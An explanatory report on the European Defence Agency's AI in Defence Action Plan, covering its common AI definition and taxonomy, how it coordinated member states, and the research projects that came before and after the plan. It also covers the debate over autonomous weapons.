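# The European Defence Agency's action plan on artificial intelligence in defence

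## The agency and its common vocabulary for AI, to 2019

The "Artificial Intelligence in Defence Action Plan" sets out how European Union member states could develop military AI together. The European Defence Agency (EDA), the EU's intergovernmental agency for joint defence capabilities, research and armaments, finalised it at the end of 2020, after about three years of preparation. Part of that preparation went into getting experts from different countries to use the term "artificial intelligence" in the same way.

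*Defence and artificial intelligence* (Clapp, 2025), a briefing for the European Parliament, notes that Russia's war on Ukraine has shown how important AI has become for gathering intelligence, running autonomous systems and operating in cyberspace. Adoption is uneven across European NATO countries, according to *Europeanising NATO* (2026), from Estonia's International Centre for Defence and Security (ICDS). The centre wants these countries to be able to use military AI without the United States, and thinks this will take collective as well as national effort. The action plan was an early attempt at such collective effort. But EDA can only coordinate governments, not command them, which shaped its work on AI from the start.

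### What EDA can and cannot do

EDA was founded in 2004 and is based in Brussels. The Council of the European Union set its statute and operating rules in *Council Decision (CFSP) 2015/1835* (2015), so the governments that use the agency also write its rules. It is a small agency. In *Tendencias tecnológicas en el ámbito europeo de la Defensa*, a lecture to a Spanish military academy, Ignacio Montiel Sánchez (2019) put its staff at about 145 and its 2018 budget at €32.5 million, with a network of 2,500 experts in the member states. At that time EDA had 27 members, every EU country except Denmark. Montiel Sánchez was EDA's project officer for information technologies and worked on its AI vocabulary.

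The Steering Board makes the agency's decisions. It consists of the member states' defence ministers or, in other formations, officials such as research directors, with a representative of the European Commission. EDA is the only EU agency whose board meets at ministerial level. The Board agrees priorities and approves projects. In November 2026, for example, the ministers backed eight fields in which states should develop capabilities together, including cruise missiles and a secure defence cloud, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *EU agrees on eight areas for defence cooperation* (2026). EDA's staff prepare the Board's decisions. They gave it several papers and presentations on AI, according to Army Recognition's *European Defence Agency workshop with industry on Artificial Intelligence*.

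None of this obliges a state to buy or build anything. A minister can endorse a priority in Brussels, but only the national government controls its defence budget. *OSRA*, an undated European Defence Agency brochure, likewise states in its glossary that the participating member states "develop/own the capabilities".

The money follows the same logic. EDA pays for small studies and prizes out of its own operating budget, and the sums are modest: Montiel Sánchez's slides show €30,000 for an innovation prize on AI. Larger research needs governments to pay. The slides value EDA's research projects from 2004 to 2017 at about €1 billion, far more than an agency of this size could have found by itself. Most of the choice lies in how states join:

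- In a "Category B" project, the idea comes from below and a state takes part only if it opts in.
- In a "Category A" programme, the direction comes from above and a state takes part unless it opts out.

Participation is therefore voluntary even in a Category A programme. One project that states opted into is CRAI, which uses AI to protect military radio and radar against jamming and similar electronic warfare attacks. Shephard Media's *EDA turns its thoughts to cognitive radio and radar* reported that the Steering Board had approved the launch and that Germany, the Netherlands and Poland were taking part. Cooperation was slow even among these three willing countries. CRAI's name was already on a slide in October 2019, but the three-year project was not planned to start until 2021.

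Ideas for such projects come largely from the Capability Technology Groups, or CapTechs. In each, experts from government, industry and universities cover one technical field, such as radar, ammunition or naval systems. In 2019 there were 12 CapTechs, plus two working groups, one on cyber defence and one on energy and the environment. Each CapTech writes its own research agenda. Without coordination, these agendas would be unconnected and reflect what each group's engineers found interesting.

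EDA responded with the Overarching Strategic Research Agenda (OSRA), a shared list of defence research priorities. It combines the CapTechs' view of which technologies are promising with the military needs that member states have already agreed. The experts fill in a grid, with technologies down the side and military tasks along the top, and put a cross wherever a technology matters to a task. They use the grid to define "technology building blocks", each of which is one research priority with a description of the technology gap, its military relevance, the maturity of the technology and any related projects.

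According to the European Defence Agency's March 2019 fact sheet *Overarching Strategic Research Agenda (OSRA)*, the member states' research directors approved 139 of these blocks in December 2018. EDA then began writing a roadmap for each, including possible sources of funding. The roadmaps are advice to defence ministries on whether to lead an ad hoc project, contribute to one or stay out, and the ministries' own experts helped write them.

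AI fits awkwardly into this scheme. The European Defence Agency's undated *OSRA Technology Building Blocks* lists 136 blocks, only two of which have AI in their titles. One concerns information processing and the other decision support, and both pair AI with "big data". But the list also includes cognitive radars, image processing, cooperation between robots and autonomous responses to cyberattacks, all of which may well depend on AI. Montiel Sánchez's slides mention AI under munitions, ships, radar, energy management and war games. Because AI turns up in nearly every group, no one group is its natural owner, and each can easily end up with its own understanding of the term.

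### Conflicting meanings and the 2019 blueprint

In a 2020 issue of *European Defence Matters*, the European Defence Agency's magazine, Montiel Sánchez described several years of talks with national experts who meant different things by "AI" and "deep learning". Deep learning uses many-layered artificial neural networks, loosely modelled on nerve cells, to learn patterns from large amounts of data. It was behind the recent leaps in image and speech recognition, and many people had started to use "deep learning", or the wider term "machine learning", as if it covered all of AI.

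Without a common vocabulary for AI, the agency has more difficulty matching partners. Suppose two ministries both report an "AI project" on logistics, but one has a program that follows rules written by supply officers and the other has a neural network trained on maintenance records. The ministries may have little to share, and nobody would know that from the label. The agency could also miss that two projects are very similar because one ministry files its work under "automation".

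Around 2017 EDA decided to draw up a preliminary blueprint for promoting and coordinating AI innovation across its member states. The Steering Board approved it in February 2019. Panagiotis Kikiras, EDA's head of unit for technology and innovation, recalled in the magazine that there had been many waves of excitement about AI in defence since the Second World War, and that most had faded. Kikiras thought this one was different because of massive processing power and huge, almost real-time databases.

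The blueprint had three phases: building a common understanding of AI in defence, identifying the defence applications that AI could affect, and compiling an overview of national strategies to show where states might work together. The draft action plan grew out of the overview. Common understanding had to come first because a survey of AI work is of little use if respondents count different things as AI. EDA planned three products for this first phase: a definition, a glossary and a taxonomy, or classification of AI by type. It completed all three in December 2019.

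### The definition

Many existing definitions compare machines with human intelligence, or lean on words such as "reasoning" and "cognition". EDA rejected that approach because those terms are themselves poorly defined. It looked instead for what the magazine calls a "minimum common denominator", based on what AI does. The result treats AI as a capability that algorithms provide, namely that of "selecting, optimal or sub-optimal choices from a wide possibility space". (The stray comma is in the original.)

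EDA's definition of AI centres on choosing among many options. For example, the number of possible orders in which a supply convoy could visit 30 stops has 33 digits. A planning program can't try them all, so it has to search more efficiently and may settle for a route that is good but not the best. The definition calls such a choice "sub-optimal", which is a little unfortunate because the word, read literally, also covers bad choices. Montiel Sánchez's paraphrase, "quasi-optimal", is closer to what EDA presumably meant.

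The selection must also serve "specific goals". On the same road map, the route selected depends on whether the goal is the shortest trip or the least exposure to enemy fire. The wording does not specify who sets the goal or limit AI to any kind of task, military or otherwise.

Two further elements describe how an algorithm may pursue its goal. One is "adaptivity to the surrounding dynamical conditions", as when a radio moves off a jammed frequency or the convoy planner finds a new route after a bridge goes down. The other is learning, for which EDA names three sources. An algorithm can learn from its own experience (such as the outcome of earlier routes), from data supplied by others (such as labelled photographs), or from data it generates itself (as a game-playing program does when it plays against itself).

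Adaptation and learning appear in the definition after the word "including", so they are most naturally read as examples of strategies, not conditions that every system must meet. A planner with fixed rules that never learns would still count as AI, provided it chooses from a wide enough range of options to reach a goal.

This matches EDA's treatment of machine learning, which it defines as an ability that algorithms can have "to model systems by learning from the data these systems produce". A machine-learning program extracts patterns from past data and uses them to predict outcomes for new inputs. EDA classes machine learning as a subset of AI because many AI algorithms lack this ability. The convoy planner, for example, can search for routes without learning from past convoys. Deep learning is in turn a subset of machine learning, and EDA says its spectacular success has led people to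 mistake the part for the whole.

The definition is very broad. It does not specify how many options make a possibility space "wide", and much ordinary scheduling software would probably qualify. The breadth seems a reasonable compromise, since it let 27 governments agree without settling what intelligence is. But calling something "AI" in EDA's sense conveys little about it, so the agency had to use its taxonomy to distinguish between kinds of AI. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), written by a working group, uses the definition in the EU's AI Act rather than EDA's earlier one.

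### The taxonomy

EDA found no comprehensive taxonomy of AI to adopt. Finland's defence ministry was working on one but, as far as Montiel Sánchez knew, had not finished. EDA did not try to write a complete one itself. Kikiras said the aim was to do what was feasible and to group areas of activity in ways that would help the agency develop AI projects. A complete taxonomy would not have been worth the effort anyway, because the field changes so fast. EDA planned to keep its taxonomy on its website and update it regularly.

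The taxonomy has three branches: algorithms, the functions they carry out, and supporting or related areas. Montiel Sánchez showed its top-level headings in October 2019, two months before completion and with approval still pending, so the final wording may differ. The taxonomy later became part of the OSRA Defence Technology Taxonomy, in a chapter on AI.

| Heading, October 2019 | Plain gloss (not EDA's wording) |
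|---|---|
| **A. Algorithms and strategies for decision making** | **How the system reaches a choice** |
| A01 Symbolic, logic-based and knowledge-based | Rules and facts that people write down |
| A02 Connectionist by artificial neural networks | Networks of simple linked units, including deep learning |
| A03 Probabilistic, decision trees and metaheuristics | Estimates of likelihood, chains of tests, and search methods for very large problems |
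| **B. Functions provided by AI algorithms** | **What the system does for its user** |
| B01 Natural language processing | Work with human language |
| B02 Computer vision | Finding and recognising things in images |
| B03 Situational awareness | A picture of what is going on around a force |
| B04 Navigation | Position and route |
| B05 Analytics | Patterns in data |
| **C. Features, characteristics and related concepts** | **What surrounds or supports it** |
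| C01 Perception, conditioning and data format | How sensor data arrive, and in what shape |
| C02 Machine learning | Learning from data |
| C03 Computing infrastructure and hardware | The chips and computers underneath |
| C04 Man-to-machine interaction | How people and the system work together |
| C05 Machine to machine | How machines exchange information |
| C06 Distributed AI | Several machines sharing a task |
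| C07 Embodied intelligence | AI in a physical body, such as a robot |
| C08 AI ethics | Moral limits and duties |
| C09 Modelling and simulation | Artificial settings for tests and training |

A project gets a place under each of the three branches, and Montiel Sánchez claimed that together they can characterise any project that deals with AI. Separating the branches also clears up the confusion over machine learning, a term people use both for the ability to learn and for the algorithms that have it. The ability is at C02, and neural networks, the best-known algorithms of this kind, are at A02.

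Other choices look more arbitrary. The C branch, for example, includes both computer chips and ethics. The same slides list six areas where AI would matter most in defence, among them cyber operations, operational planning and predictive maintenance, but none of these appears in the five function headings. They would have to go under "analytics" or "situational awareness", or on some lower level. This is tolerable for a tool meant to cluster projects, but a ministry looking for partners in cyber defence would struggle to find them using the B headings alone.

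The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published its first report on an AI definition and taxonomy in February 2020, two months after EDA had finished its work. The second edition, *AI Watch. Defining Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, builds its taxonomy from keywords for the core domains of AI research, because the purpose was to monitor the field. It mentions classification by algorithm family and by function as complementary approaches. EDA had used both together, which suits an agency that needs to know what a project is for as well as how it works. According to EDA's magazine, the Commission's research department also took an interest in EDA's taxonomy.

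A system that spots small drones in camera images can illustrate the scheme, though it is not one of EDA's own cases. If the system uses a neural network to spot them, the algorithm falls under A02. Its function is computer vision, B02, and B03 also applies if it plots the drones on a commander's map. Image resolution and format fall under C01, training on labelled pictures of drones and birds under C02, and the processor beside the camera under C03. C04 covers the alarm that an operator confirms or dismisses, and C05 covers any bearing the camera passes to a nearby radar. C08 becomes much more important if someone proposes to connect the system to a gun.

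If hand-written rules about size, speed and shape replaced the neural network, A01 would replace A02, and C02 would no longer apply because the system would not learn. B02 would still apply. The rule-based version would probably perform worse, but it would still choose among many possible readings of each image, so it would still be AI by EDA's definition. A ministry looking for partners in drone detection would find both systems under B02. A ministry that wanted to share training pictures would also look under C02, where it would find only the neural network.

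## The action plan of 2020 and the coordination it set up

Once EDA had its definition and taxonomy, it began the blueprint's second phase and searched its own research for military applications that AI could change. Kikiras told the agency's magazine in June 2020 that defence planners at all levels knew too little about AI and were trying to use it to improve the systems they already had. Kikiras thought this was worth doing but that it overlooked the larger changes AI could bring. For example, armed forces survey the Arctic with ships and satellites and could do it more nimbly with unmanned systems, but a planner who starts from the existing ships will probably just ask for better ones.

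### From a survey of governments to a draft

In the third phase, which dealt with governments, EDA commissioned a study of national strategies and learned that few member states had an AI strategy specifically for defence. Most had only a general reference to defence in a national AI strategy. This made coordination harder because EDA had few defence strategies to compare for overlaps.

The study identified gaps where states might work together. Kikiras named data management, ethics, the certification of AI systems, and standardisation. Any ministry needs these before it can use AI widely, whatever equipment it plans to buy.

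ISDEFE's *Iniciativas de Innovación en Defensa vinculadas a la Inteligencia Artificial* (2022), a set of slides from a Spanish state-owned engineering company, describes some of the practical problems. Military data are often sensitive or scarce, and European countries have trouble collecting them together because their procedures differ. Someone also has to label the data before many machine-learning programs can learn from them. According to the slides, certification requires not only test methods but also doctrine, purchasing, training and an understanding of how AI systems fail, including catastrophically.

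EDA based its draft action plan on the member states' requirements and gave national capitals until May 2020 to comment. Formal validation was to follow by the end of the year. In September 2020 the agency held an online workshop with more than 230 participants, including experts from 20 member states. According to Army Recognition, they discussed the definition and taxonomy, the obstacles to military AI and the requirements for trusted systems. They expected AI to have a large effect on predictive maintenance, simulation and combining data from several sensors.

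The workshop came four months after the national governments' deadline, so industry probably had little influence on the plan's main points. It had a better chance of influencing the strategic research agenda on AI, a separate document that EDA wanted to write next. The agency said it particularly needed companies and universities while that agenda was at an early stage.

### Who approved the plan

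The European Defence Agency (EDA) "finalised" the plan at the end of 2020, according to its *Annual Report 2020* (2021). A year later, EDA's magazine gave December 2020 as the date of approval, and EDA's *Annual Report 2021* has "adopted end of 2020". The words "approved" and "adopted" suggest a decision by the Steering Board, but none of the three publications states which body made the decision or gives the exact date.

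The defence ministers probably did not adopt the action plan. They met as the Steering Board on 20 November 2020, and the summary by the Council of the EU (2020) lists three items: a review of European defence planning, the agency's 2021 budget of €37.5 million and its planning framework for 2021 to 2023. The framework may well have covered work on AI, but approving it did not amount to adopting the plan.

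The research directors are the more likely candidates. The European Defence Agency's *100th Steering Board, devoted to defence innovation* (2021) reports that they met as the Steering Board in December 2021 and discussed AI, and that their agenda included a similar action plan on emerging disruptive technologies. EDA's director for research had expected approval of that second plan the same month. This is only circumstantial evidence for what happened a year earlier. The agency's news list for December 2020 and January 2021 has no item on the AI plan.

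Armaments directors and capability directors have their own Steering Board formations, so if only the research directors approved the plan, the officials who buy equipment and plan forces may never have had to take a position on it. Governments did back the subject in general terms when the Council of the EU, in its guidelines for EDA's work in 2021, named AI among the wider EU policies whose defence aspects the agency should work on.

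### What the plan contains

EDA does not appear to have published the plan's text, so readers have to piece together its contents from the agency's descriptions. Members of the public can request documents from EDA, but of the 21 requests it received in 2020, it granted only three in full and three in part. It refused eleven and did not hold the documents requested in the other four. Its grounds for withholding material included defence and military matters.

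The action plan's stated purpose was to identify "ways and means" for member states to develop military AI together. In 2021 EDA began carrying out the plan's actions. It started to identify "high-level strategic" technology building blocks and prepared three projects. One was to explore a shared pool of defence data, and the other two were about whether armed forces could rely on AI systems.

The project on trusted AI was to analyse what a defence system must offer before people can justifiably trust it. The magazine lists human oversight, technical robustness and safety, traceability and accountability, and data governance. For software that flags suspicious vehicles in drone footage, these might translate into the following questions:

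- Does an operator confirm each alert before anyone acts on it?
- Does the software still work in fog, or when the enemy uses camouflage?
- Can investigators later find out why it flagged a particular vehicle, and who was responsible for the decision?
- Where did the training images come from, and who may use them?

The magazine uses a strict definition of human oversight, equating it with the "human-in-the-loop rule", under which a system waits for a person's decision. Many people also use "oversight" for arrangements in which the system acts by itself and a person can only step in to stop it. The two are very different in a fast engagement, and it is not public which one the plan requires.

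The remaining project concerned verification, validation and certification. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that it does what its users need. Certification is an authority's formal acceptance of the system, based on evidence from these checks. All three are difficult for software that learns. A tester can compare a hand-written rule with the specification, but a neural network has no such rule for each case, and new training data can change its behaviour.

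EDA wanted to map the requirements for one EU framework to validate and certify military AI. One expected benefit was faster approval, for example of networks that repair their own security holes. Kikiras planned to study how the EU's aviation safety and cybersecurity agencies had developed their methods and to borrow what suited military use. Test facilities and the choice of reference models were further problems. For example, Kikiras did not yet know what testers should compare an intelligence-gathering swarm of drones against.

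The magazine called this project "daunting" because certification involves so many regulators, institutions and companies. It was also only a first step, since mapping requirements does not certify any system. The European Defence Agency's 2025 TAID white paper places itself in the context of the action plan and covers both trusted AI and the analysis of verification, validation and certification requirements.

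These projects clearly reflect the 2020 study's findings. The data pool addresses data management, the trusted AI project covers much of ethics, and certification has its own project. Standardisation has no separate project, although a common certificate would probably require common standards. It is unclear whether the plan includes further actions, deadlines or a budget, or assigns tasks to particular countries.

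### How coordination was meant to run

The plan did not create a new body with authority over national AI programmes. It relied on the machinery that EDA already used for other technologies, with one addition, the strategic research agenda on AI. Put together from the agency's descriptions, the intended sequence was roughly this:

1. National experts in the CapTechs work out where AI could help in their own fields. They also find out what other member states are doing, as well as countries such as the United States, Singapore and China.
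2. EDA combines their views with those of industry and universities in the strategic research agenda, which sets priorities for AI across all the fields.
3. The CapTechs turn the priorities into technology building blocks with roadmaps.
4. Interested member states negotiate an ad hoc project.

EDA had a precedent in cyber defence, where a working group had written a research agenda that followed OSRA's requirements. The European Defence Agency's *EDA workshop held on autonomous cyber responses* (2019) describes its purpose as "informed prioritisation".

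AI, which appears in nearly every CapTech, needed something similar. ISDEFE's slides group 16 of EDA's building blocks under four headings: automatic information processing, advanced algorithms, decision-making in autonomous systems, and the relation between humans and machines. The blocks range from guided missiles to unmanned vessels and virtual reality. Missile and ship experts may both need a way to test image recognition in bad weather, and without a common agenda they could easily pay for it twice.

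EDA made good progress on the roadmaps. In 2020 alone it drew up 95 detailed agendas for individual building blocks across all technologies, about two-thirds of the number of blocks the research directors had approved in 2018.

The research agenda on AI went less well. EDA was already gathering contributions from industry in September 2020, and it promised in its annual report for that year that the agenda would complement the action plan. But Finabel, a centre that helps European armies work together, reported in *European Defence Agency is Ready to Pursue Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2021) that the agency held another workshop in June 2021 to begin developing the agenda.

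The AI section of the European Defence Agency's report for 2021 does not mention the agenda, although the report says research agendas on energy and space were in preparation. No finished agenda on AI appears to be public. EDA may have completed one for internal use or included the work in its general research agenda.

The CapTechs continued to develop AI projects and roadmaps in 2021 without waiting for the second step in the sequence. Its absence probably made it harder to set priorities across fields. Each group could still decide what mattered most in its own field, but there was no agreed document for comparing, say, an AI project on radar with one on logistics.

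Getting governments to agree was another bottleneck. At the end of 2020 EDA had around 50 research projects under way, worth €278 million, and another 37 under negotiation. A year later about 40 were under way, worth €233 million, and 46 were under negotiation. These figures cover every field, not just AI, and one year is too short to establish a trend, but they are consistent with projects being proposed faster than governments could agree on them. One of EDA's research coordinators credited the roadmaps with helping to prepare projects, which they could have done even as the number awaiting agreement grew.

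The European Defence Agency (EDA) depended on governments to start projects. For example, it used a study on detecting difficult targets to propose an opt-in project, and called both the study and the project "perfectly aligned" with the action plan. The project could start in 2022 only if member states accepted it (EDA, *EDA study calls for stronger focus on AI-supported detection, recognition of targets*, 2022).

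### Why intelligence is harder to share than automation

EDA's staff expected some kinds of AI to suit cooperation better than others. Kikiras told the agency's magazine that the CapTech experts were eager and had plenty of possible projects, but that things became more difficult at the strategic level. Montiel Sánchez explained that tactical AI mostly automates functions on vehicles, aircraft and other platforms. Strategic AI supports intelligence and decision-making, and cooperation on it "immediately gets more complicated" because of the parties' sensitivities.

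Montiel Sánchez did not spell out these sensitivities, but they may arise from what joint development would reveal. Two countries that develop navigation software together have to share terrain data and details of their sensors. Training examples for software that analyses intelligence can show whom each country watches, by what means and how well. Software that advises commanders may also reflect national doctrine and the risks a government is willing to take. ISDEFE's slides similarly list the division of data by country and by level of trust among the obstacles to AI.

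Kikiras was concerned about the "different levels of AI maturity" among member states, which made cooperation even harder. A country with advanced intelligence software has little reason to share it with partners who can offer nothing comparable in return.

The AI projects that EDA launched in 2020 fit this expectation. They covered radio and radar (CRAI), drone services, and navigation over unknown terrain. In 2021 the agency did start a project on imagery intelligence, but its partner was the EU Satellite Centre, which already analyses images for the EU. Governments can presumably share such work more easily where they have already agreed to share the images.

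### The objection about autonomous weapons

Cooperation is thus easiest on the functions of military platforms, which are also the functions closest to weapons. Marischka (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in European Defence*, objects that EU programmes promote autonomous weapons. The Left in the European Parliament backed the study, and Özlem Alev Demirel, a member of the group, wrote its introduction, "Why resistance is necessary!"

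Marischka looks at the programmes that led to the European Defence Fund, the EU's fund for joint defence research and development, and at the place of AI and autonomous systems in their priorities. The study came out shortly before EDA finalised the action plan, so it does not critique the plan itself. But EDA was closely involved in the programmes, as it oversaw the list of shared military needs and managed the fund's forerunner, the Preparatory Action on Defence Research, for the Commission.

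EDA's own material gives the objection some support. The 2019 slides by Montiel Sánchez mention swarms of drones that could overload enemy air defences, and unmanned aircraft with a fully autonomous mode. In November 2021, EDA's magazine suggested that robots might one day make it unnecessary to send people to the front line. It added, as opponents of autonomous weapons have long warned, that this would completely alter the threshold for military intervention because governments would no longer face political consequences for soldiers' deaths.

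None of this shows that EDA has developed a weapon that chooses and attacks people by itself. An aircraft can fly autonomously while a human makes every decision to fire. But much of the underlying software is the same, and a program that recognises and tracks vehicles can be used to warn a convoy or to guide a missile.

The position of EDA and its member states is that humans should stay in control of AI-based systems. Montiel Sánchez's slides list human control as a research priority, including whether operators can observe, understand and predict what a system does. The trusted AI project also covers human oversight. Finabel reports that EU member states took part in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, where participants agreed that humans must keep the level of control necessary to meet legal and ethical norms. Boulanin, Goussac and colleagues (2020) report that several member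 states called in 2019 for more collaboration on military AI and more national deliberation about it.

This is a reasonable answer to the charge that EU governments want weapons without human control. Finabel writes that many of them are "strictly opposed" to AI in defence, but its source is a review of positions on fully autonomous weapons, so the opposition is probably to those. However, "a necessary level" of control is very open to interpretation. Finabel also thinks that EU states might be forced to follow if other countries start to build such weapons, so they may abandon the commitment in an arms race. EDA's answer would be more convincing if it cited a passage of the action plan that rules these weapons out, but if the plan has one, the agency has not made it public.

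## Research projects and shared data since 2020

Since EDA has not published the action plan, the agency's research projects are the best evidence of what the plan changed. EDA's report for 2020 describes the plan and then lists three AI projects launched that year: CRAI, AUDROS and ATENA. The Steering Board had approved all three before EDA finalised the plan at the end of the year, so they did not result from it.

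### Three projects older than the plan

According to the European Defence Agency's (EDA) magazine, AUDROS ("Autonomous Drone Services") grew out of an arrangement that EDA and the European Space Agency (ESA) signed in March 2017. The two agencies wanted better ways to detect chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats. ESA invited proposals for studies worth up to €350,000 each, which both agencies would fund. One contract for the full amount went to two Czech companies, a Polish company and a Czech military research institute.

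Their study ran from January to December 2018 and ended before the Steering Board approved the AI blueprint in February 2019. The partners put a modified off-the-shelf quadcopter in a hangar where it could recharge itself between flights. They fitted it with radiation and gas sensors and flew it over the institute's grounds in search of a chemical leak. The readings went to mapping software that fire brigades already used. The European Space Agency's *AUDROS*, a summary of the study, concludes that the service was technically and commercially feasible.

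The two agencies then agreed on a demonstration project. They probably signed in December 2019, since Space War's *ESA and EDA joint research* puts the signing in the month before the announcement and Defence Online (2020) reported it in mid-January. By the time the project ended, the drones had two jobs: mapping fires, floods and chemical spills for emergency crews, and chasing intruding drones to catch them in a net. According to NAE, an aerospace industry network in Normandy, the Czech prison service worked closely with the consortium because smugglers fly goods over prison walls.

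AUDROS had an unusually concrete outcome. The project finished in January 2023, and the first contract to deliver the system followed early that year, according to the European Space Agency's later summary, also titled *AUDROS*. The summary describes the drones as "autonomous" or "automatic" and does not mention AI. But the net-carrying drone steers by an onboard 3D vision system once it gets close to its target, so it probably meets EDA's very broad definition of AI. EDA was entitled to list AUDROS under AI, but the action plan cannot have caused a project that began almost three years earlier.

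The plan is slightly more likely to have influenced CRAI. EDA was considering the project by 2019, but announced the Steering Board's approval on 31 August 2020, after a draft of the plan had gone to national capitals. The draft may have helped persuade governments to support the project, though there is no evidence that it did.

The project concerns "cognitive" radios and radars, which monitor the radio spectrum, find free frequencies and adapt when conditions change. An ordinary radio can hop between frequencies in a pattern fixed in advance, but a cognitive one could, in principle, recognise what a jammer is doing and choose its next frequency accordingly. Shephard Media reported that CRAI would identify new kinds of interference from past experience and specify the requirements for a common system. The project was to produce a study rather than a working radio.

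The partners needed signals to train the AI. *Advances in CRAI project*, from the Polish communications company KenBIT, lists the signals the company helped prepare: laboratory signals with many kinds of modulation, jamming signals, and signals from military radios, some of them in real operating conditions. It also describes a spectrum display tool that the partners used to check that the AI module was working correctly.

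KenBIT's *Working meeting as part of the EDA's CRAI project in Ulm, Germany* reports that the review of the first stage took place on 15 November 2022 at the headquarters of the project leader, the German sensor maker Hensoldt. The project was due to end in 2024, according to Shephard Media's *EDA seeks to harden military systems in contested EW environments*.

KenBIT names eight participating organisations, all German or Polish. The Netherlands was one of the three countries in the original announcement, so it either took part in some other way or dropped out. No budget or final results appear to be public, so it is unclear whether AI did any better than existing protection against jamming.

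### ATENA's comparison with a conventional method

ATENA also had its approvals by January 2020. It aimed to let a vehicle navigate by camera over unfamiliar terrain more accurately than existing methods allowed. The military interest is fairly obvious, since an enemy can jam satellite navigation but not a camera's view of the ground. The European Space Agency's *Artificial Intelligence for Terrain relative Navigation in Unknown Environment (ATENA)* lists the Spanish technology company GMV as the contractor and the project as closed.

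*Artificial Intelligence for Terrain Relative Navigation in Unknown Environments*, a 2023 conference paper by Avilés, Quoos and other engineers from GMV and ESA, almost certainly describes the result. It names neither ATENA nor EDA, but the title, contractor and aim match. The paper starts from a known weakness of camera navigation. The usual method tracks ground features from one image to the next, and small errors add up.

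Their system therefore stores landmarks. On early passes, it picks out distinctive points and works out their positions using a rough model of the terrain. On a later pass, it finds the same points and uses the angle at which they appear to calculate the camera's position. The only AI in the system is a neural network that chooses and describes these points. The engineers could replace it with SIFT, a hand-designed method from 1999, without changing the rest of the system, which made it possible to see what the AI contributed.

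They tested both versions in a simulation of Hera, ESA's mission to a pair of asteroids. Hera's navigation uses feature tracking and an altimeter, but the new versions did not have the altimeter.

| Navigation method | Mean position error near the larger asteroid | Mean position error at the end of the fly-by |
|---|---|---|
| Feature tracking and altimeter (Hera's own) | 14.4 m | 20.7 m |
| Feature tracking and landmarks, with the neural network | 9.4 m | 26.9 m |
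| Feature tracking and landmarks, with SIFT | 7.6 m | 17.1 m |

Landmarks clearly helped, but the neural network did not. It was less accurate than the older method at both points, and by the end of the fly-by it was also less accurate than Hera's existing navigation. Avilés and colleagues found that the network's points clustered along shadows and the asteroid's edge. It also matched fewer of them and performed poorly when the distance to a landmark changed, especially on rocky surfaces. The engineers still thought the AI version had potential but needed more work.

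This was one test of one network with a 2019 design, and a newer network might well beat the conventional method. An asteroid is also an odd substitute for a battlefield, since it has no smoke, snow or trees. Still, ATENA is the only one of these projects with a published comparison against a good conventional method, and a claim that AI worked means little without one.

### What AI added to cameras and radar

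In its ARTINDET study (2020–2021), EDA looked at how AI could help detect and track small, fast-moving targets in a complex battlefield. The sensors were high-resolution cameras and synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes gathered along a flight path into a detailed image. A drone carrying such sensors collects more data than it can send to the ground. Even when the images arrive, an operator may overlook a target that hardly stands out from its background.

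AI prepared the images and helped select which ones to use. It also fused camera and radar images, so that an object barely visible in one might still show up in the other. Deep-learning algorithms then marked the objects of interest. All of this was meant to fit into a drone's hardware and software, which would shorten the time between seeing something and deciding how to respond.

The researchers assembled camera and radar images for two scenarios. In a city, the algorithm mainly had to identify critical buildings, and on the open sea it had to find ships. The European Defence Agency reported a "considerable improvement" in detection and identification, but its summary gives no figures, so the size of the improvement is unclear. The scenarios are also an odd match for the study's purpose, because buildings do not move and ships are neither small nor fast compared with attack drones. The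 techniques may work on harder targets, but neither scenario tests that directly.

The study's main recommendation for cooperation was an EU database of military images for training and testing AI. It also called for longer measurement campaigns, better algorithms, suitable hardware, and work on standardising, validating and certifying AI. In 2021, EDA prepared projects under the action plan that covered both data and certification. ARTINDET began before the plan existed, so this overlap probably arose because its researchers had met the same obstacles as others in the field.

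AIDRIT, the opt-in project that EDA proposed as a follow-up, is a more plausible product of the plan because it came afterwards and would have taken up these recommendations. But EDA described it only as aligned with the plan, and thought the European Defence Fund might also take up the topic. It is unclear whether AIDRIT went ahead. EDA's optical sensors group later planned a 2026 project on the related problem of detecting camouflage, but the agency does not present it as a successor.

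### From studies to trials, 2021 to 2026

Other AI studies came from EDA's regular research activities, and GMV (2021) announced that it had won two of them. SAFETERM, which EDA started in 2020, studied how computer vision could find a safe landing place for large drones that suffer several failures at once and lose contact with their pilots. EDA also wanted to learn whether such software could run on real aircraft electronics, and how an authority might certify it.

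The second study, AI-GNCAir, was about using AI safely to guide and control aircraft. GMV and the Polytechnic University of Madrid were to propose a general design and then compare it in simulation with traditional ways of combining sensor data, much as in ATENA. GMV traced the study to the research agenda of the CapTech for guidance, navigation and control, so it could have arisen without the action plan.

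The European Defence Fund makes it even harder to credit the plan with any growth in joint AI work since 2020. The Commission gave more than €25.5 million to four AI projects from the fund's 2021 calls, according to Shephard Media's *European Commission allocates over €25.5 million to AI projects*. The projects covered imagery intelligence, cyber defence, language software and improved AI for military use. A company with a good idea for military AI had good reason to apply to the fund with or without EDA's plan, so the fund's money is at least as good an explanation for any growth.

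By 2024 EDA had moved on to trials with military users in its Hub for EU Defence Innovation, which tests technology that armed forces might adopt quickly. The hub ran a project on AI in wargaming in 2024, and in 2025 it tested AI decision support for air and missile defence, according to EDA's *Annual Report 2025*. Such software might rank incoming missiles by the danger they pose and suggest which interceptor to use against each.

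This step is notable because EDA staff had warned in 2020 that cooperation gets harder once AI supports decisions. A trial is probably easier to agree on than a joint system, since nobody has to share real war plans. But EDA has given no results from the air defence test, saying only that the work "informs future experimentation and adoption". It is therefore unclear whether the software gave good advice or whether officers followed it.

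The planned study of generative AI, which produces text, images or code, had not begun when EDA wrote its report for 2025. This was late, because ChatGPT had been public for three years and soldiers and officials had presumably been trying such tools for much of that time. Other work was under way, including studies of AI in missiles and munitions, air combat, and forecasting the weather on Earth and in space. EDA had also launched a project that uses AI to design prototypes of stealth drones.

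The European Defence Agency does not attribute any of these trials and studies to the action plan, but it mentions the plan in connection with a November 2025 meeting in Tallinn on autonomous systems, where governments, NATO, Ukraine and industry discussed trustworthy AI. So the plan was still a point of reference five years later, at least for discussions of data and testing.

EDA members' spending on AI is not public. At the end of 2025 the agency had 52 research projects in progress and another 82 under negotiation, worth a combined €788 million across all fields of defence research. One materials programme accounts for €63 million of that, and the projects under negotiation, worth €490 million, may never start. The number under negotiation had more than doubled since the end of 2020, while the number in progress had hardly changed.

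### The search for shared data

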